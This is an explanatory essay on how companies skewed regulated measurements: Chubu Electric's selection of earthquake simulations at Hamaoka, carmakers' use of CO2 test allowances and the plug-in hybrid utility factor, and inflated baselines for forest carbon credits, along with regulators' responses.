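Hamaoka counts as falsification because the company misrepresented to the NRA how it chose its simulations. In method 1, the submitted wave was the closest to the average of the 20 submitted simulations, but the company's claim that it had made 20 simulations and taken the closest was false. It had made hundreds or thousands and chosen the set it liked. In method 2, the 20 were not even a random sample, so the NRA could learn nothing about the earthquake from their average.

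The timing complicates this for the older cases. The dates in Chubu Electric's report show that 70 of the 225 cases were final before the January 2019 meeting. If the earlier documents did not say how the company selected its waves, as the August 2018 objection suggests, those cases began as undisclosed selection and became falsification when the company described the 20-wave procedure as its method. Calling a method 2 wave "representative" does seem to have been false from the start, since the staff knew the wave was not typical. But a method 1 wave might be only slightly weaker than average, and the word is vague enough to cover it.

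Commentators differ on what counts as fabrication. CNIC's *Data Fabrication Found in Formulating the Basic Earthquake Ground Motion* (2026), a statement by a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, calls the whole affair fabrication. It faults the first method because the company used an undisclosed procedure that left room for arbitrary choice, and the second because the company deliberately used a procedure that underestimates the shaking. Koshun Yamaoka, the NRA commissioner in charge of reviewing earthquake data, said that the company had manipulated diagrams to make its data look plausible, and that the equivalent in research misconduct would be fabrication or falsification.

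If Chubu Electric had disclosed method 1, making more than 20 simulations probably would not have broken any rule. In the record, the 20-wave procedure is the company's own account of its method, not an NRA requirement, and extra simulations give a better estimate of the average. The company could have made 100 sets and submitted the one whose average was closest to the average of all 2,000 simulations. This would have been more accurate than the procedure it described.

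The reason for choosing a particular set would have been harder to disclose. If staff had said they compared 100 representative waves and picked a convenient one, the NRA would hardly have accepted that reason. So disclosure would probably have made method 1 formally permissible but removed any advantage from using it.

The way the staff practised method 1 would have broken the company's own safety rules even if the company had disclosed the method. Those rules, which the law requires, include the plant's quality-management plan, which called for a written plan covering the procedures and records for this kind of work. The department never wrote such a plan for the standard ground motion. A few people reviewed each choice of wave without recording their reasons, and they often instructed the contractor in meetings and emails.

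The evidence of a deliberate search is much stronger here than at the German banks or JPMorgan. The staff looked at the results before choosing, discarded the rest, and then selected 19 other waves to make it look as if they had followed a neutral rule. Honest error can't explain the selection of those 19 waves. Tetsuya Toyoda, who headed the company's nuclear power department, said there was probably an intention to make the shaking look smaller.

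Motivated judgement may still have shaped how the staff saw their own work. The committee found that they had developed their own theory to justify it, as CBC News (2026) reports in *"They had their own theory of justification"*. They may have sincerely thought the plant was safe and the NRA was demanding too much. Top managers had made an early restart a main business target and harshly reprimanded the team over delays. This would explain why the staff wanted weaker waves, and perhaps why they felt entitled to them. But people who believe their method is sound have less reason to hide it from the regulator.

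The case also shows how a company can move from a milder form of selection to falsification. For about six years, method 1 gave the staff the results they wanted and required them only to stay silent about the other sets. They turned to method 2 when, under the NRA's stricter assumptions about A-17, method 1 was no longer enough.

### What the regulator has changed

The NRA suspended its review of Chubu Electric's Hamaoka plant in January 2026, began an inspection, and ordered the company to give a full account under Article 67 of the reactor regulation law (2026), which carries penalties for false statements. On 26 November the company submitted an improvement plan to the industry minister, who had separately demanded an explanation. It also announced disciplinary action against seven former executives, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal*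 (2026).

The NRA's reviews of earthquake simulations seem to have changed much less. In January it planned to urge other power companies to prepare appropriate documents for their own reviews. According to CNIC, it did not plan to check them for similar manipulation, because its inspections had found no decline in their safety culture. CNIC objects that the inspections had found no decline at Chubu Electric either, until someone reported the manipulation. The group wants companies to submit and publish their primary data, make every calculation traceable, and name the people and contractors who carried it out.

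On 24 November 2026 Kotaro Tatsumi, a Communist member of parliament, asked the NRA to run its own simulations as a cross-check. The NRA declined, according to *Regulator should run its own analyses* (2026) in the party's newspaper, Shimbun Akahata. Wakasugi's blog post *On reading the investigation report on the Hamaoka case* (2026) reports that the committee had meanwhile listed, among the causes of the affair, features of the system that made misconduct hard to detect.

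The example of the 800-gal wave suggests that a cross-check can be small. The NRA would have needed new random numbers, since rerunning the company's 20 simulations would only have reproduced the same results. The average of 20 new runs would have a standard deviation of 34 gal, so it would almost certainly fall within 100 gal of the true average of 1,000 gal, far above the company's 801. Even five new runs would probably reveal a large gap.

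Method 1 would be harder to catch this way. An honest company has a little under a 1% chance of drawing a representative wave as low as 910 gal, so a single case could be due to chance, however many runs the regulator made. The NRA would have to compare many cases to see whether the company's representative waves were low too consistently for chance to explain. It would also have to count derived cases together with the cases they came from, because they share random numbers and their results aren't independent.

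## Car emissions: test allowances and assumed driving habits

For many years, the rules let European carmakers lower a car's official CO2 figure by preparing the car carefully for a physical test.

The official figure matters because each maker has a fleet target, which limits the average emissions of the new cars it sells in a year. For 2025 to 2029, the EU-wide target is 93.6 grams of CO2 per kilometre, adjusted for the weight of each maker's cars. A maker pays €95 per car for each gram over its target, according to *Good on Paper* (LeRaffl, 2026). A maker that sells a million cars and misses its target by five grams would owe €475 million.

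### From a coasting car to an official figure

In the laboratory, a car follows a fixed pattern of speeds on rollers while instruments measure its exhaust. The rollers must resist the wheels as strongly as the air and the road would. The carmaker measures this resistance, called the road load, beforehand.

The usual method is the coast-down test, which Suarez, Komnos and colleagues (2023), in *2025 and 2030 CO2 emission targets for Light Duty Vehicles*, describe for the European Commission's research centre. On a test track, the maker lets a representative car roll from a high speed, such as 130 km/h, and times how long it takes to slow through each band of speeds. For a car of mass $m$ that slows by $\Delta v$ in time $\Delta t$, the resisting force is

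$$F = m\,\frac{\Delta v}{\Delta t}$$

Suppose a 1,500 kg car takes 8 seconds to slow from 105 to 95 km/h, a drop of 2.78 metres per second. The average force slowing it is 521 newtons. If better preparation lets the car roll for 9 seconds over the same speed range, the force is 463 newtons, or 11% less. The maker fits a curve $F(v)=f_0+f_1v+f_2v^2$ through the results for all the speed bands, and the laboratory sets its rollers to follow that curve.

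The road load is therefore a model of the car that the carmaker itself supplies. If overcoming road load takes two-thirds of the energy the wheels need in the laboratory, and braking wastes the rest, an 11% lower road load cuts that energy by about 7%. The CO2 figure falls by slightly less, because the engine also burns fuel while the car stands still.

### What the old test allowed

Until 2017 Europe used the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), a test from the 1970s. Makers and researchers called the loose points in its rules "flexibilities". TNO (2012), a report by a Dutch research organisation, lists several that affect the coast-down. Suarez and colleagues describe others, as does *Ending the cheating and collusion* (2018), by the campaign group Transport & Environment. The rough values below are for an invented car whose tyres, air resistance and braking each take a third of the energy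 at the wheels.

- Tyres. The maker could fit tyres with low rolling resistance and over-inflate them. Tyres with 10% less resistance would cut CO2 by about 3%.
- Vehicle preparation. The maker could adjust the wheel alignment, remove parts and choose a favourable track. If this cut air resistance by 5%, CO2 would fall by nearly 2%. A battery charged before the test also saved fuel, because the engine had less electricity to generate.
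- Temperature. The laboratory could be anywhere between 20 and 30°C, and a warm engine uses less fuel after starting. The new test corrects its results to 14°C, the European average.
- Rounding. The rollers simulated the car's weight in steps of about 110 kg, so the laboratory could test a car of 1,420 kg as if it weighed 1,360 kg. That would be worth about 1.4%.
- Tolerances. A maker could apply one declared value to cars that emitted up to 4% more.

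Together, the four quantified allowances would lower this car's emissions figure by 10%, or 15 g/km if it really emits 150 g/km. Each looks small alone, and a carmaker could use all of them without inventing a measurement. Removing parts is the most doubtful item on the list, and Transport & Environment calls it a blatant misuse of badly drafted rules.

TNO also estimated the total effect for the Commission. According to Zemo Partnership's *TNO report says that CO2 reductions are overstated due to test-cycle 'flexibilities'*, TNO attributed at least a third of the official fall in emissions, 9 g/km, to how carmakers handled the test procedure, and up to two-thirds to better technology.

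### How far official figures moved away from the road

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, compares official fuel-use figures with those that drivers report, for example on the German website spritmonitor.de. Transport & Environment used ICCT data for the gap between official and reported figures. The last column below can be calculated from the other two.

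| Year | Official average for new cars | Gap | Average on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 172 g/km | 9% | 187 g/km |
| 2017 | 119 g/km | 42% | 169 g/km |

Official emissions fell by 31% and real emissions by only 10%. If the gap between the two had stayed at 9%, the official average for cars sold in 2017 would have been 155 g/km. The widening gap therefore accounts for 36 g/km of the 53 g/km drop in the official figure.

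Little of the increase in the percentage came from cars becoming more efficient, though makers have argued that it had to rise because a fixed amount of extra fuel is a larger share of a smaller total. The gap was about 15 g/km in 2000, and 15 g/km would have been 13% of the 2017 figure, not 42%.

Not all of the 36 grams came from test allowances. ICCT (2013) also lists growing use of air conditioning, which the test left switched off, and technologies that save more fuel in the test than on the road, such as start-stop, which turns the engine off when the car is stationary. Transport & Environment puts the effect of extra equipment at only about 4 percentage points of the gap. Fitting start-stop because it does well in the test is a response to the incentive, but it does improve the car and does not bias the measurement.

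The timing suggests that incentives mattered. ICCT found that the gap between official and real-world CO2 figures grew especially fast after 2007–2008, when several countries began to tax cars by their CO2 figures and the EU introduced binding targets. There is no reason honest errors would have grown faster then. But the timing doesn't show how much of the growth came from test allowances and how much from start-stop systems, because both became more valuable to carmakers at the same time.

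Europe began to replace the old test in 2017 with the Worldwide harmonised Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP). The new test is longer, includes faster acceleration, and uses a more realistic car weight. Each car also gets its own CO2 value, and manufacturers may not declare less than they measured. For German cars the gap dropped to 8% in 2018, according to Clean Energy Wire (2024), but ICCT (2024) found that it had reached 14.1% by 2022.

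### When high figures became useful

The old and new tests gave different results for the same car, so the EU had to convert its targets. It planned to multiply each maker's old target by the ratio of its average emissions under the two tests in 2020. In simplified form, with $W$ for the new test's average and $N$ for the old one's,

$$T_{2021} = 95\times\frac{W_{2020}}{N_{2020}}$$

The Commission proposed to set the targets for 2025 and 2030 as percentage cuts from the resulting 2021 level. Carmakers that had spent years lowering their figures now had a reason to raise $W$ while keeping $N$ low. *CO2 emission standards for cars and vans*, by the German research institute Oeko-Institut, describes this as a huge incentive that the Commission created unintentionally. Forest owners have a similar incentive when they estimate the baseline for their own carbon credits.

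Suppose a maker's cars average 100 g/km under the old test and 116 under the new. Its 2021 level is 110.2 g/km, and a 15% cut brings the 2025 target to 93.7. If the maker declares 4.5% more than it measured, the level rises to 115.2 and the target to 97.9. If it later declares what it measures, it needs a real cut of only 11%.

In July 2018 the Commission reported that carmakers seemed to be inflating their declared WLTP emissions. Its research centre had examined 114 data sets and found that declared values were on average 4.5% above measured ones (BVRLA, *Carmakers accused of inflating WLTP emissions levels*). For some models the difference reached 13% (Müller 2018, *EU carmakers 'inflating' emissions to skew carbon targets*). Under the old test, declared values had typically been about 4% below measured ones.

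The Commission also saw some evidence that carmakers were inflating the measurements themselves. In its account, which Transport & Environment quotes, some cars began the new test with an empty battery, which the engine had to recharge. Some had start-stop systems that did not operate, and some changed gear at higher engine speeds. The estimated effect was about 5%, on top of the 4.5%.

In 2018, carmakers were allowed to declare a high value because the rules set only a minimum. Transport & Environment said that starting with an empty battery broke the rules of the new test, and that a device that detected the test and turned off start-stop was almost certainly illegal.

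The change from 4% below to 4.5% above is better evidence of gaming than the growth of the gap, because the same makers moved their figures in the opposite direction when their incentive reversed. But part of the change came from the new rules, which no longer let makers declare less than the measured value and required a margin of 1% above it if they ran only one test. A cautious maker might also add a little more in case a later inspection found higher emissions. These reasons could explain one or two points of the 4.5%, but hardly a difference of 13%.

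The German carmakers' association replied that reporting higher emissions would be counterproductive, Volkswagen ruled out any artificial increase, and PSA, which made Peugeots and Citroëns, said there was no cheating. Higher figures do raise the tax on a car. Transport & Environment saw this as a sign of collusion, since no company would accept the disadvantage alone. But the conversion for 2021 to 2024 used each maker's own ratio, so a maker could gain from inflating its figures whatever its rivals did.

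In 2019 the EU changed the rule so that the 2025 and 2030 targets start from the values that makers measured in 2020 and had to send to the Commission. Suarez and colleagues calculated a 2021 level of 110.1 g/km and, from that, a 2025 target of 93.6 g/km. The targets for 2021 to 2024 still used the declared values, so any inflation in those values made the targets easier to meet.

Judging by the final numbers, the change worked fairly well. Dividing 110.1 by the old target of 95 gives a ratio of 1.16. In 2018 Transport & Environment had expected honest measurement to give a ratio of 1.10 to 1.15, but it had found 1.36 in a sample of only 24 model variants and warned that the 2025 target could end up at 110 g/km. Compared with the expected range, a ratio of 1.16 means that measured values may have been about 1 to 5% too high.

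The inflated values may also explain why the gap under the new test grew so quickly. If makers overstated their declared values by 4.5% before 2021 and then stopped, a gap of 8% would rise to about 13% with no change in the cars or in how people drove them. This rise would account for most of the increase ICCT found. The same increase would occur if makers learned to exploit the new test, and both may have happened.

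### Plug-in hybrids and the assumed share of electric driving

A plug-in hybrid has a battery that the owner can charge from the mains and an engine for when the battery runs down. The laboratory measures the car in both modes, but its official figure also depends on how much people drive in each. The utility factor $U$ is the share of driving that the rules assume to be electric. If the car emits $C_e$ in electric mode and $C_f$ on fuel, its official figure is

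$$C = U\,C_e + (1-U)\,C_f$$

The utility factor depends on the car's electric range $d$:

$$U = 1-\exp\left(-\sum_{j=1}^{10} c_j\left(\frac{d}{d_n}\right)^{j}\right)$$

The regulation fixes the ten constants $c_j$ and the distance $d_n$. A larger $d_n$ means a lower assumed share. Oeko-Institut gives the values of $d_n$ in the EU's rules and estimates how much real consumption would still exceed official consumption under each value. The middle columns of the table apply these values to a car with a range of 80 km that emits 160 g/km on petrol and nothing in electric mode.

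| Rule | $d_n$ | Assumed electric share | Official CO2 | Average gap for real cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Until 2024 | 800 km | 87% | 22 g/km | over 300% |
| 2025–2026 | 2,200 km | 59% | 66 g/km | about 100% |
| Planned from 2027 | 4,260 km | 38% | 99 g/km | about 40% |

The car is the same in every row. Its official emissions triple between the first row and the second, and the planned correction would add another 33 g/km.

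Since 2021, new cars have carried a meter that records how much fuel or electricity they use and how far they travel. In EU data, 220,000 plug-in hybrids emitted an average of 145 g/km on the road, compared with an official figure of 24 g/km, according to The Next Web's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating*. Ariadne, a German research project, found that real consumption rose slightly to 6.0–6.2 litres per 100 km between the 2021 and 2023 registration years. Over the same period, the official figure for petrol plug-ins fell from 1.7 to 1.25 litres.

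The main reason is that owners charge their cars less often than the rules assume, but the rules also wrongly assume that electric driving is nearly clean. The engine often starts even in electric mode, for instance when the driver needs more power. Oeko-Institut found that even well-charged plug-ins average at least 64 g/km. If the car in the table emitted 64 g/km in electric mode, it would still average 77 g/km when driven in that mode for the assumed 87% of its distance, more than three times the official 22 g/km.

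EU regulators set the utility factor for all carmakers, so no maker can try several values and submit the most favourable. Makers still supply the electric range used in the formula. They can also design cars that do well under the formula and ask regulators to keep it favourable.

The car and supplier industries did the last of these openly on 2 March 2026, when they sent the president of the Commission a letter headed *Freezing of the PHEV Utility Factor under EURO 7 and EURO 6* (2026). In June the Commission still planned to apply the next correction on 29 November. Tuoi Tre News' *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030* (2026) reports that on 28 November the Commission proposed postponing it until 1 January 2030 for plug-in hybrids with an electric range of at least 80 km. The Commission said the delay would give makers time to invest in better plug-ins and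 encourage longer ranges. From 2030 it intends to update the factor regularly from real driving data.

The freeze is not yet law. The Commission wants it to apply retroactively from 29 November, and member states and the European Parliament can object, according to Business Quarter's *EU proposes delay to hybrid emissions changes* (2026). LeRaffl expects a committee of national representatives to vote on 8 December.

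If a maker sells a million cars a year and a tenth of them are like the one in the table, the freeze would lower its fleet average by 3.3 g/km. If the maker is already at its limit, this reduction would save it about €310 million a year in penalties, or the cost of selling more electric cars to avoid them.

The correction would not have fully closed the gap. Transport & Environment (2025) estimated that real emissions would still have been 18% above official ones, lower than Oeko-Institut's figure of 40%. Ariadne considered the planned adjustment about the right size. Regulators have therefore known for some time that the current factor is too high, and roughly by how much. Even if the original value was an honest mistake, keeping it until 2030 would be a political decision.

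### Volkswagen's defeat device

In 2015 Volkswagen admitted to manipulating millions of diesel cars so that they emitted less nitrogen oxides (NOx) in the laboratory than on the road. The cars carried a defeat device, software that recognised the test and changed how the engine ran. This was illegal, and it was falsification, because the laboratory measured real exhaust from an engine running as it never would in normal driving. Researchers exposed it by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads with portable instruments.

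Test allowances moved official CO2 figures much more than the defeat device did, because the device was designed to hide NOx. TNO's estimate of 9 g/km is an average across new cars in general, and any maker could use the allowances without fear of prosecution. For NOx, the defeat device may well have had the larger effect. CO2 and NOx do different kinds of harm, so the two methods can't be ranked on a single scale.

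Whether a practice was legal is also a poor guide to how much it weakened the regulation. Transport & Environment calculated that EU rules should have cut new-car emissions by 39 g/km between 2008 and 2020, but that the growing gap between test and on-road emissions eliminated 21 g/km of that cut. Much of that loss came from practices the rules did not forbid.

### The makers' defence

The makers' best argument is that a test is a set of rules to meet, not a forecast of each driver's fuel use. Every maker worked under the same rules, and one that declined the allowances would have looked worse than its rivals, with higher taxes for its customers and a fleet target that was harder to meet. ICCT itself wrote that nothing in its analysis suggested illegal conduct, and that the old test was not originally designed to measure fuel consumption or CO2. Volkswagen also pointed out in 2018 that independent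 institutions carry out the tests under neutral supervision.

This is a good defence against a charge of dishonesty, because a regulator who leaves tyre pressure open can expect makers to choose the most favourable pressure. It is a weaker defence of the results. A constant gap does little damage, because legislators can set a lower target to allow for it. A growing gap lets makers meet a target meant to cut real emissions, even though much of the reduction appears only in the laboratory. The defence also doesn't cover practices that break the test's own rules, such as starting with an empty battery to raise the figure.

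### Tests on the road and fuel meters

The EU has since added on-road tests for pollutants such as NOx, known as Real Driving Emissions tests. TNO (2017) described them as the way to secure low emissions on the road. Software that recognises a laboratory cycle is of little use in ordinary traffic, and a carmaker has less control over weather and route than over laboratory conditions.

The fuel meters can be used to check CO2 emissions for every model, and a maker can't improve the result by preparing one test car. In the Commission's first large comparison, which covered cars registered in 2021, petrol cars emitted 23.7% more than their official values and diesel cars 18.1% more, according to Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions*. Both figures are higher than ICCT's 14.1% for cars registered in Germany in 2022, but the samples differ. According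 to Autocar's *Report finds WLTP hugely over-estimates car fuel economy*, the Commission said its early data were not yet broad or representative enough for firm conclusions.

The law requires the Commission to monitor readings from cars' fuel meters, but a car's official figure still comes from the laboratory. Transport & Environment wanted the EU to base its targets on real fuel consumption. But consumption also depends on the owner. A maker could fairly object to paying a penalty because company-car drivers with free petrol never plug in their hybrids, although the maker also decides how quickly the car charges and how often the engine starts in electric mode. Averaging over many thousands of cars reduces this problem, because unusual drivers largely cancel out and a model that consistently uses more fuel than rivals with similar owners is easy to spot.

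Meter data also arrive late. The Commission did not report on cars registered in 2021 until March 2024, after makers had sold cars for two more years under the same official figures.

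## Forest carbon credits: choosing what would have happened

Forest protection projects sell carbon credits based on a baseline, which is an estimate of how much of a forest people would have cleared if nobody had protected it. Until recently, the developer selling the credits usually made this estimate. Unlike a car's emissions on the road, which a fuel meter eventually shows, the amount people would have cleared can never be measured.

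These projects are called REDD+, short for reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation. A developer pays for patrols or supports local farmers, for example, and receives one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide the project is supposed to have kept out of the air. Companies buy the credits to offset their own emissions. Verra, a private American organisation, runs the largest certification scheme, the Verified Carbon Standard. Verra approves the methods for calculating baselines and issues the credits.

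### From a baseline to credits

Let $B$ be the deforestation expected without the project and $O$ the deforestation observed in it, both in hectares, and let $c$ be the carbon dioxide released by clearing one hectare. Then

$$\text{credits}=c\,(B-O)$$

The scheme deducts some credits in case the project only moves the clearing elsewhere, and holds others in reserve in case the forest later burns.

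The project area itself says little about $B$, because it is mostly intact forest with hardly any past clearing. The developer therefore measures past deforestation in a wider reference region and projects it onto the project area. West, Bomfim and Haya (2024), in *Methodological issues with deforestation baselines compromise the integrity of carbon offsets*, describe the choices that Verra's four most widely used methods left open:

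- The method. Each of the four has its own formula and conditions.
- The reference region. It had to resemble the project area in features such as slope and forest type, generally to within 10 or 20%. One method set no numerical limit.
- The historical window, commonly the ten years before the project.
- The projection. A developer could use the average past rate or extend a trend, and one method allowed any kind of simulation. Two methods also required a map of deforestation risk, which determined how much of the region's expected clearing fell inside the project.

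A hypothetical project covers 100,000 hectares and loses 200 hectares of forest a year, and each hectare cleared releases 400 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Two reference regions meet the similarity rules: the forest next to the project and an area along a new road. The rules also allow a window of either five or ten years.

| Reference region | Window | Past deforestation per year | Baseline per year | Credits per year |
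|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next to the project | Ten years | 0.3% | 300 ha | 40,000 |
| Next to the project | Five years | 0.4% | 400 ha | 80,000 |
| Along the road | Ten years | 0.8% | 800 ha | 240,000 |
| Along the road | Five years | 1.2% | 1,200 ha | 400,000 |

The highest baseline is four times the lowest but yields ten times as many credits, because the developer receives credits for the difference between the baseline and the 200 hectares actually lost. Raising the lowest baseline by 10%, from 300 to 330 hectares, raises the credits by 30%.

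Extending the trend would give even more credits. Deforestation along the road averaged 0.4% in the first five years and 1.2% in the last five, so a straight line through those averages gives 2% for the next five. The project would then earn 720,000 credits a year, 18 times the lowest figure, from the same satellite images. Any of these baselines might be right. If the road will soon reach the project, even 1,200 hectares could be too low, and if nobody was going to clear the forest, all the credits are worthless.

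### How far permitted baselines differ

West, Bomfim and Haya rebuilt the baselines of four certified projects. They applied all four methods to each project, using two versions of three of the methods, which gave seven alternative baselines per project. The table shows total expected deforestation from each project's start to an end year between 2017 and 2020.

| Project | Lowest alternative | Highest alternative | Developer's baseline |
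|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 363 ha | 8,713 ha | 4,547 ha |
| Peru | 3,092 ha | 77,943 ha | 26,528 ha |
| DR Congo | 11,271 ha | 60,512 ha | 66,896 ha |
| Colombia | 931 ha | 3,166 ha | 8,735 ha |

On average, the highest alternative was more than 14 times the lowest. This overstates the freedom of any one developer, since a method may not suit every landscape. But even within one method, the choice of software for the risk map could change the baseline a great deal. For the Brazilian project's first five years, a neural network gave a baseline of 8,713 hectares and another standard algorithm gave 320. In Peru the neural network gave the lower figure, 2,843 hectares against 11,853, so a developer who wanted the higher baseline would have had to try both.

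The rules told developers to make several maps and use the most accurate. The accuracy score, from 0 to 100%, compares simulated clearing with real clearing. Early versions of two methods required a score of at least 40 to 80%, depending on the landscape, but later versions accepted far lower scores. In a review of nine projects, the highest score was 11.7%, and three projects scored below 1%. When every map is this inaccurate, requiring developers to use the most accurate one does little to prevent them from using a map that suits them.

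Of the 28 alternatives, 23 were lower than the developer's own baseline. If each official baseline were equally likely to take any of the eight places in its project's ranking, five or fewer alternatives would be higher only about 3% of the time. The official baselines therefore look skewed upward, but differences in data could account for part of this. For the Congolese project, the developer had used a reference region about 650 km away that was apparently more populated and closer to large markets, while West, Bomfim and Haya drew one around the project. They also had to work out that project's official baseline from its expected credits.

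The ranking can't show that anyone compared baselines and kept the highest. A developer might have sincerely believed that the distant region was a good guide to the future, or might have gone ahead only with projects whose baselines came out high.

### Comparing projects with similar forests

Once a project has run for some years, researchers can compare it with unprotected forest over the same period. West, Wunder and colleagues (2023) did this in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* for projects in Peru, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Tanzania, Zambia and Cambodia. For each site they built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other areas in the same country whose combined deforestation matched the site's before the project began. Any later gap between the two is an estimate of the project's effect on deforestation. Unlike a baseline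 fixed in advance, the control reflects later changes in crop prices or government policy.

*Science* published the study in August 2023. Only eight of the 26 sites showed any evidence of reduced deforestation, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Eighteen projects had published enough information for their credits to be counted. They had expected to generate 89 million credits by 2020, but avoided deforestation backed only 5.4 million of them, or 6.1%. Sven Wunder, a co-author, wrote for the forestry research centre CIFOR that exaggerated baselines were the main reason for the difference.

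Verra called the conclusions "patently unreliable" in *A non-dogmatic critique of West et al. (2023)* (2023). Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023) wrote a fuller rebuttal, *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*. They submitted it to *Science* and urged the journal to retract the study or have it heavily revised, according to Donofrio (2023), in *Calls to retract paper claiming forest carbon credits are worthless*. Some of them had ties to the industry. One belonged to a Verra advisory group, and Mitchard worked at the satellite-mapping company Space Intelligence.

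The rebuttal's simplest objection is to West and colleagues' arithmetic. They had compared their result with the number of credits that projects expected, rather than the smaller number that Verra issued. They had also included some deforestation from before the projects began in the baselines. Correcting both errors raises the share of credits that were backed from 6.1% to 9.8%.

The satellite data also miss some clearing and report some that never happened. If the satellites detect a share $R_d$ of real clearing and wrongly mark a share $R_f$ of intact forest as cleared, then

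$$\text{measured difference}=(R_d-R_f)\times\text{true difference}$$

In wet tropical forest the factor is about 0.83, so correcting for it would raise 9.8% to about 12%. In drier parts of Africa it may be only 0.11, in which case a project that stopped all deforestation would seem to have stopped about a ninth of it. The site-by-site analysis found no reductions in Africa. Correcting for the factor would leave that estimate at zero, but with data this poor, the estimate is weak evidence that there were no reductions.

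Mitchard and colleagues' most serious criticism is that many of the controls were bad matches. The Congolese project protects dense rainforest, but three of its four control areas were mostly savanna. A logging concession covered the whole project area but none of the controls. Permian Global, a project developer, found that the main control for one project on Colombia's Pacific side was 900 km away in the Amazon. The researchers checking the baselines evidently had a good deal of freedom too, because when Mitchard and colleagues removed one step in the selection of controls, the result changed sign for seven sites. One Colombian project went from 7,000 hectares less deforestation than its control to 2,500 hectares more.

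West and colleagues had also compared working projects with sites that developers had chosen but not yet started to protect, which partly avoids this problem. They again found no significant effect. In *Demystifying the Romanticized Narratives About Carbon Credits From Voluntary Forest Conservation*, West, Alford-Jones and colleagues (2025) do not answer the rebuttal point by point, but they accept that such comparisons can be sensitive to the choice of method and that none is definitive. They still find no compelling evidence that most projects deliver what they claim.

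The 6.1% figure is therefore too precise, and probably too low. It is safer to conclude that most credits lacked backing, because other evidence agrees. West and colleagues cite a study that used a different matching technique and found that protected forest lost 0.2% a year, compared with 0.4% for similar forest elsewhere. At those rates, the invented project above would deserve 80,000 credits a year, a fifth of what it could claim by using the region along the road. Calyx Global, a firm that rates carbon credits, reports in *The ICVCM endorsement of project REDD* that it also found projects had claimed too many, and that some developers had managed to "gerrymander" their reference areas despite the guidelines.

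West and colleagues consider both honest and dishonest reasons for the high baselines. Developers may have extended alarming trends that did not last, and the rules then fixed the baseline for ten years. Developers may also have inflated the baseline to sell more credits. An earlier study covered Brazil, where a government crackdown on deforestation had made many forecasts too high. The six countries in the 2023 study had no comparable nationwide fall in deforestation, so an unforeseen change of policy is a less convincing excuse there. Wunder adds that many projects chose forests far from roads and markets, which already faced little threat.

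### California: fixed averages and chosen forests

The tropical developers chose both their assumptions and their forests, but California's programme removed most of the choice of assumptions. The California Air Resources Board lets companies meet a small part of their legal duty to cut emissions by buying credits, mostly from owners of American forests. At the start, an owner whose forest holds more carbon than its baseline receives credits for the difference.

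The owner models the baseline as the average carbon the forest would hold over 100 years under a legal and financially feasible logging plan. This baseline may not fall below "common practice", the average for similar forest in the region, which the Board calculates from a national survey. *Systematic over-crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program* (Badgley, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) found that 89% of projects had baselines within 5% of that floor. Almost every owner had modelled a baseline about as low as the rules allowed. Owners' earnings then depended on the Board's average and on which forest they enrolled.

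A baseline set at the correct regional average can still produce biased credits. Suppose forests in a region hold 120 tonnes of carbon dioxide per acre on average, with a standard deviation of 30 and a normal distribution. If only owners above the average enrol, their forests hold about 144 tonnes per acre on average, and they receive about 24 credits per acre before deductions without having to change how they manage the land. The Board's average and the owners' measurements are correct, but some of these forests would have held more carbon than average without the credits.

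The Board's regions made this easier by combining quite different forests. One region in the southern Cascades has a common practice of 121.8 tonnes per acre for mixed conifers. Its wet western part averages 150.5 tonnes, while the two drier parts average 120.6 and 100.6. Most of the region's projects are in the wet part, where an owner with 10,000 acres of average forest could receive up to 287,000 credits, worth about $3.9 million at the price Badgley and colleagues used.

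Badgley and colleagues recalculated the floor for 65 projects, comparing each with survey plots that had a similar mix of tree species. They estimated that 30.0 million of 102.1 million credits, or 29.4%, were excess, with a 90% range of 20.5 to 38.6 million. A few projects had received too few credits. In the most extreme case, a New Mexico forest of mainly Douglas fir and ponderosa pine was enrolled in a category for pinyon and juniper woodland, where the rules then set common practice at zero. It earned 4.4 million credits, all of which they judged excess. Their total assumes that every owner would have logged down to the floor, so it omits any further excess credits earned by owners who had no such plan.

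The Board replied in *California's Compliance Offset Program* (2021) that the study only compared the Board's rules with an alternative method. It objected that the new averages rest on fewer survey plots, with unknown uncertainty, and that the researchers might have cherry-picked them. It also said the researchers had ignored the legal and financial limits on logging and differences in how productive the land is.

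Some of these objections are weak. A draft of the study had already given a range of 20 to 39 million excess credits. Limits on logging can have little effect on the total when nearly all baselines are at the regional floor. The objection about land productivity is stronger because productivity could change which comparison is right for individual forests. EDF's *New Research Shows Opportunity to Improve California Forest Carbon Market* describes later work on baselines that account for both geography and tree species.

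The Board had also complained that nobody had offered "a single grain of proof" of cheating. ProPublica's *The California Air Resources Board Challenges Our Carbon Credits Investigations. We Respond* points out that its stories had not alleged cheating, because the rules allowed the practices, and that the study did not examine anyone's intentions. The clustering in carbon-rich areas fits deliberate selection by developers who knew the averages, but it also fits owners accepting an offer that was worth more to them than to others, who may not have known that the averages were flawed. The programme also meant to reward forests with unusually large stores of carbon. Fixed assumptions did not remove the selection effect, because owners could still decide whether to take part.

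### Why auditors passed the baselines

An outside auditor has to approve a project before Verra issues credits. The auditor checks whether the developer followed the approved method but, as West, Alford-Jones and colleagues note, is not asked to judge the method itself. In the invented example, an auditor would confirm that the roadside region was similar enough and that the developer had measured its deforestation correctly, and all four baselines in the table would pass.

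The developer hires and pays the auditor, who may lose future business by being strict. Bloomberg Law's *Auditors Fail in Role of Safeguarding Carbon Offsets* (2025) reports that Cary Coglianese, a law professor, and Cynthia Giles, a former adviser at the US Environmental Protection Agency, blame auditors' failures on financial incentives and an unconscious bias towards the client, which would be motivated judgement rather than deceit. Such bias could enter an audit at many points. Giles counted over 100 judgements affecting the number of credits in a single audit, according to Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025). She adds that registries and buyers also gain from a larger supply of credits.

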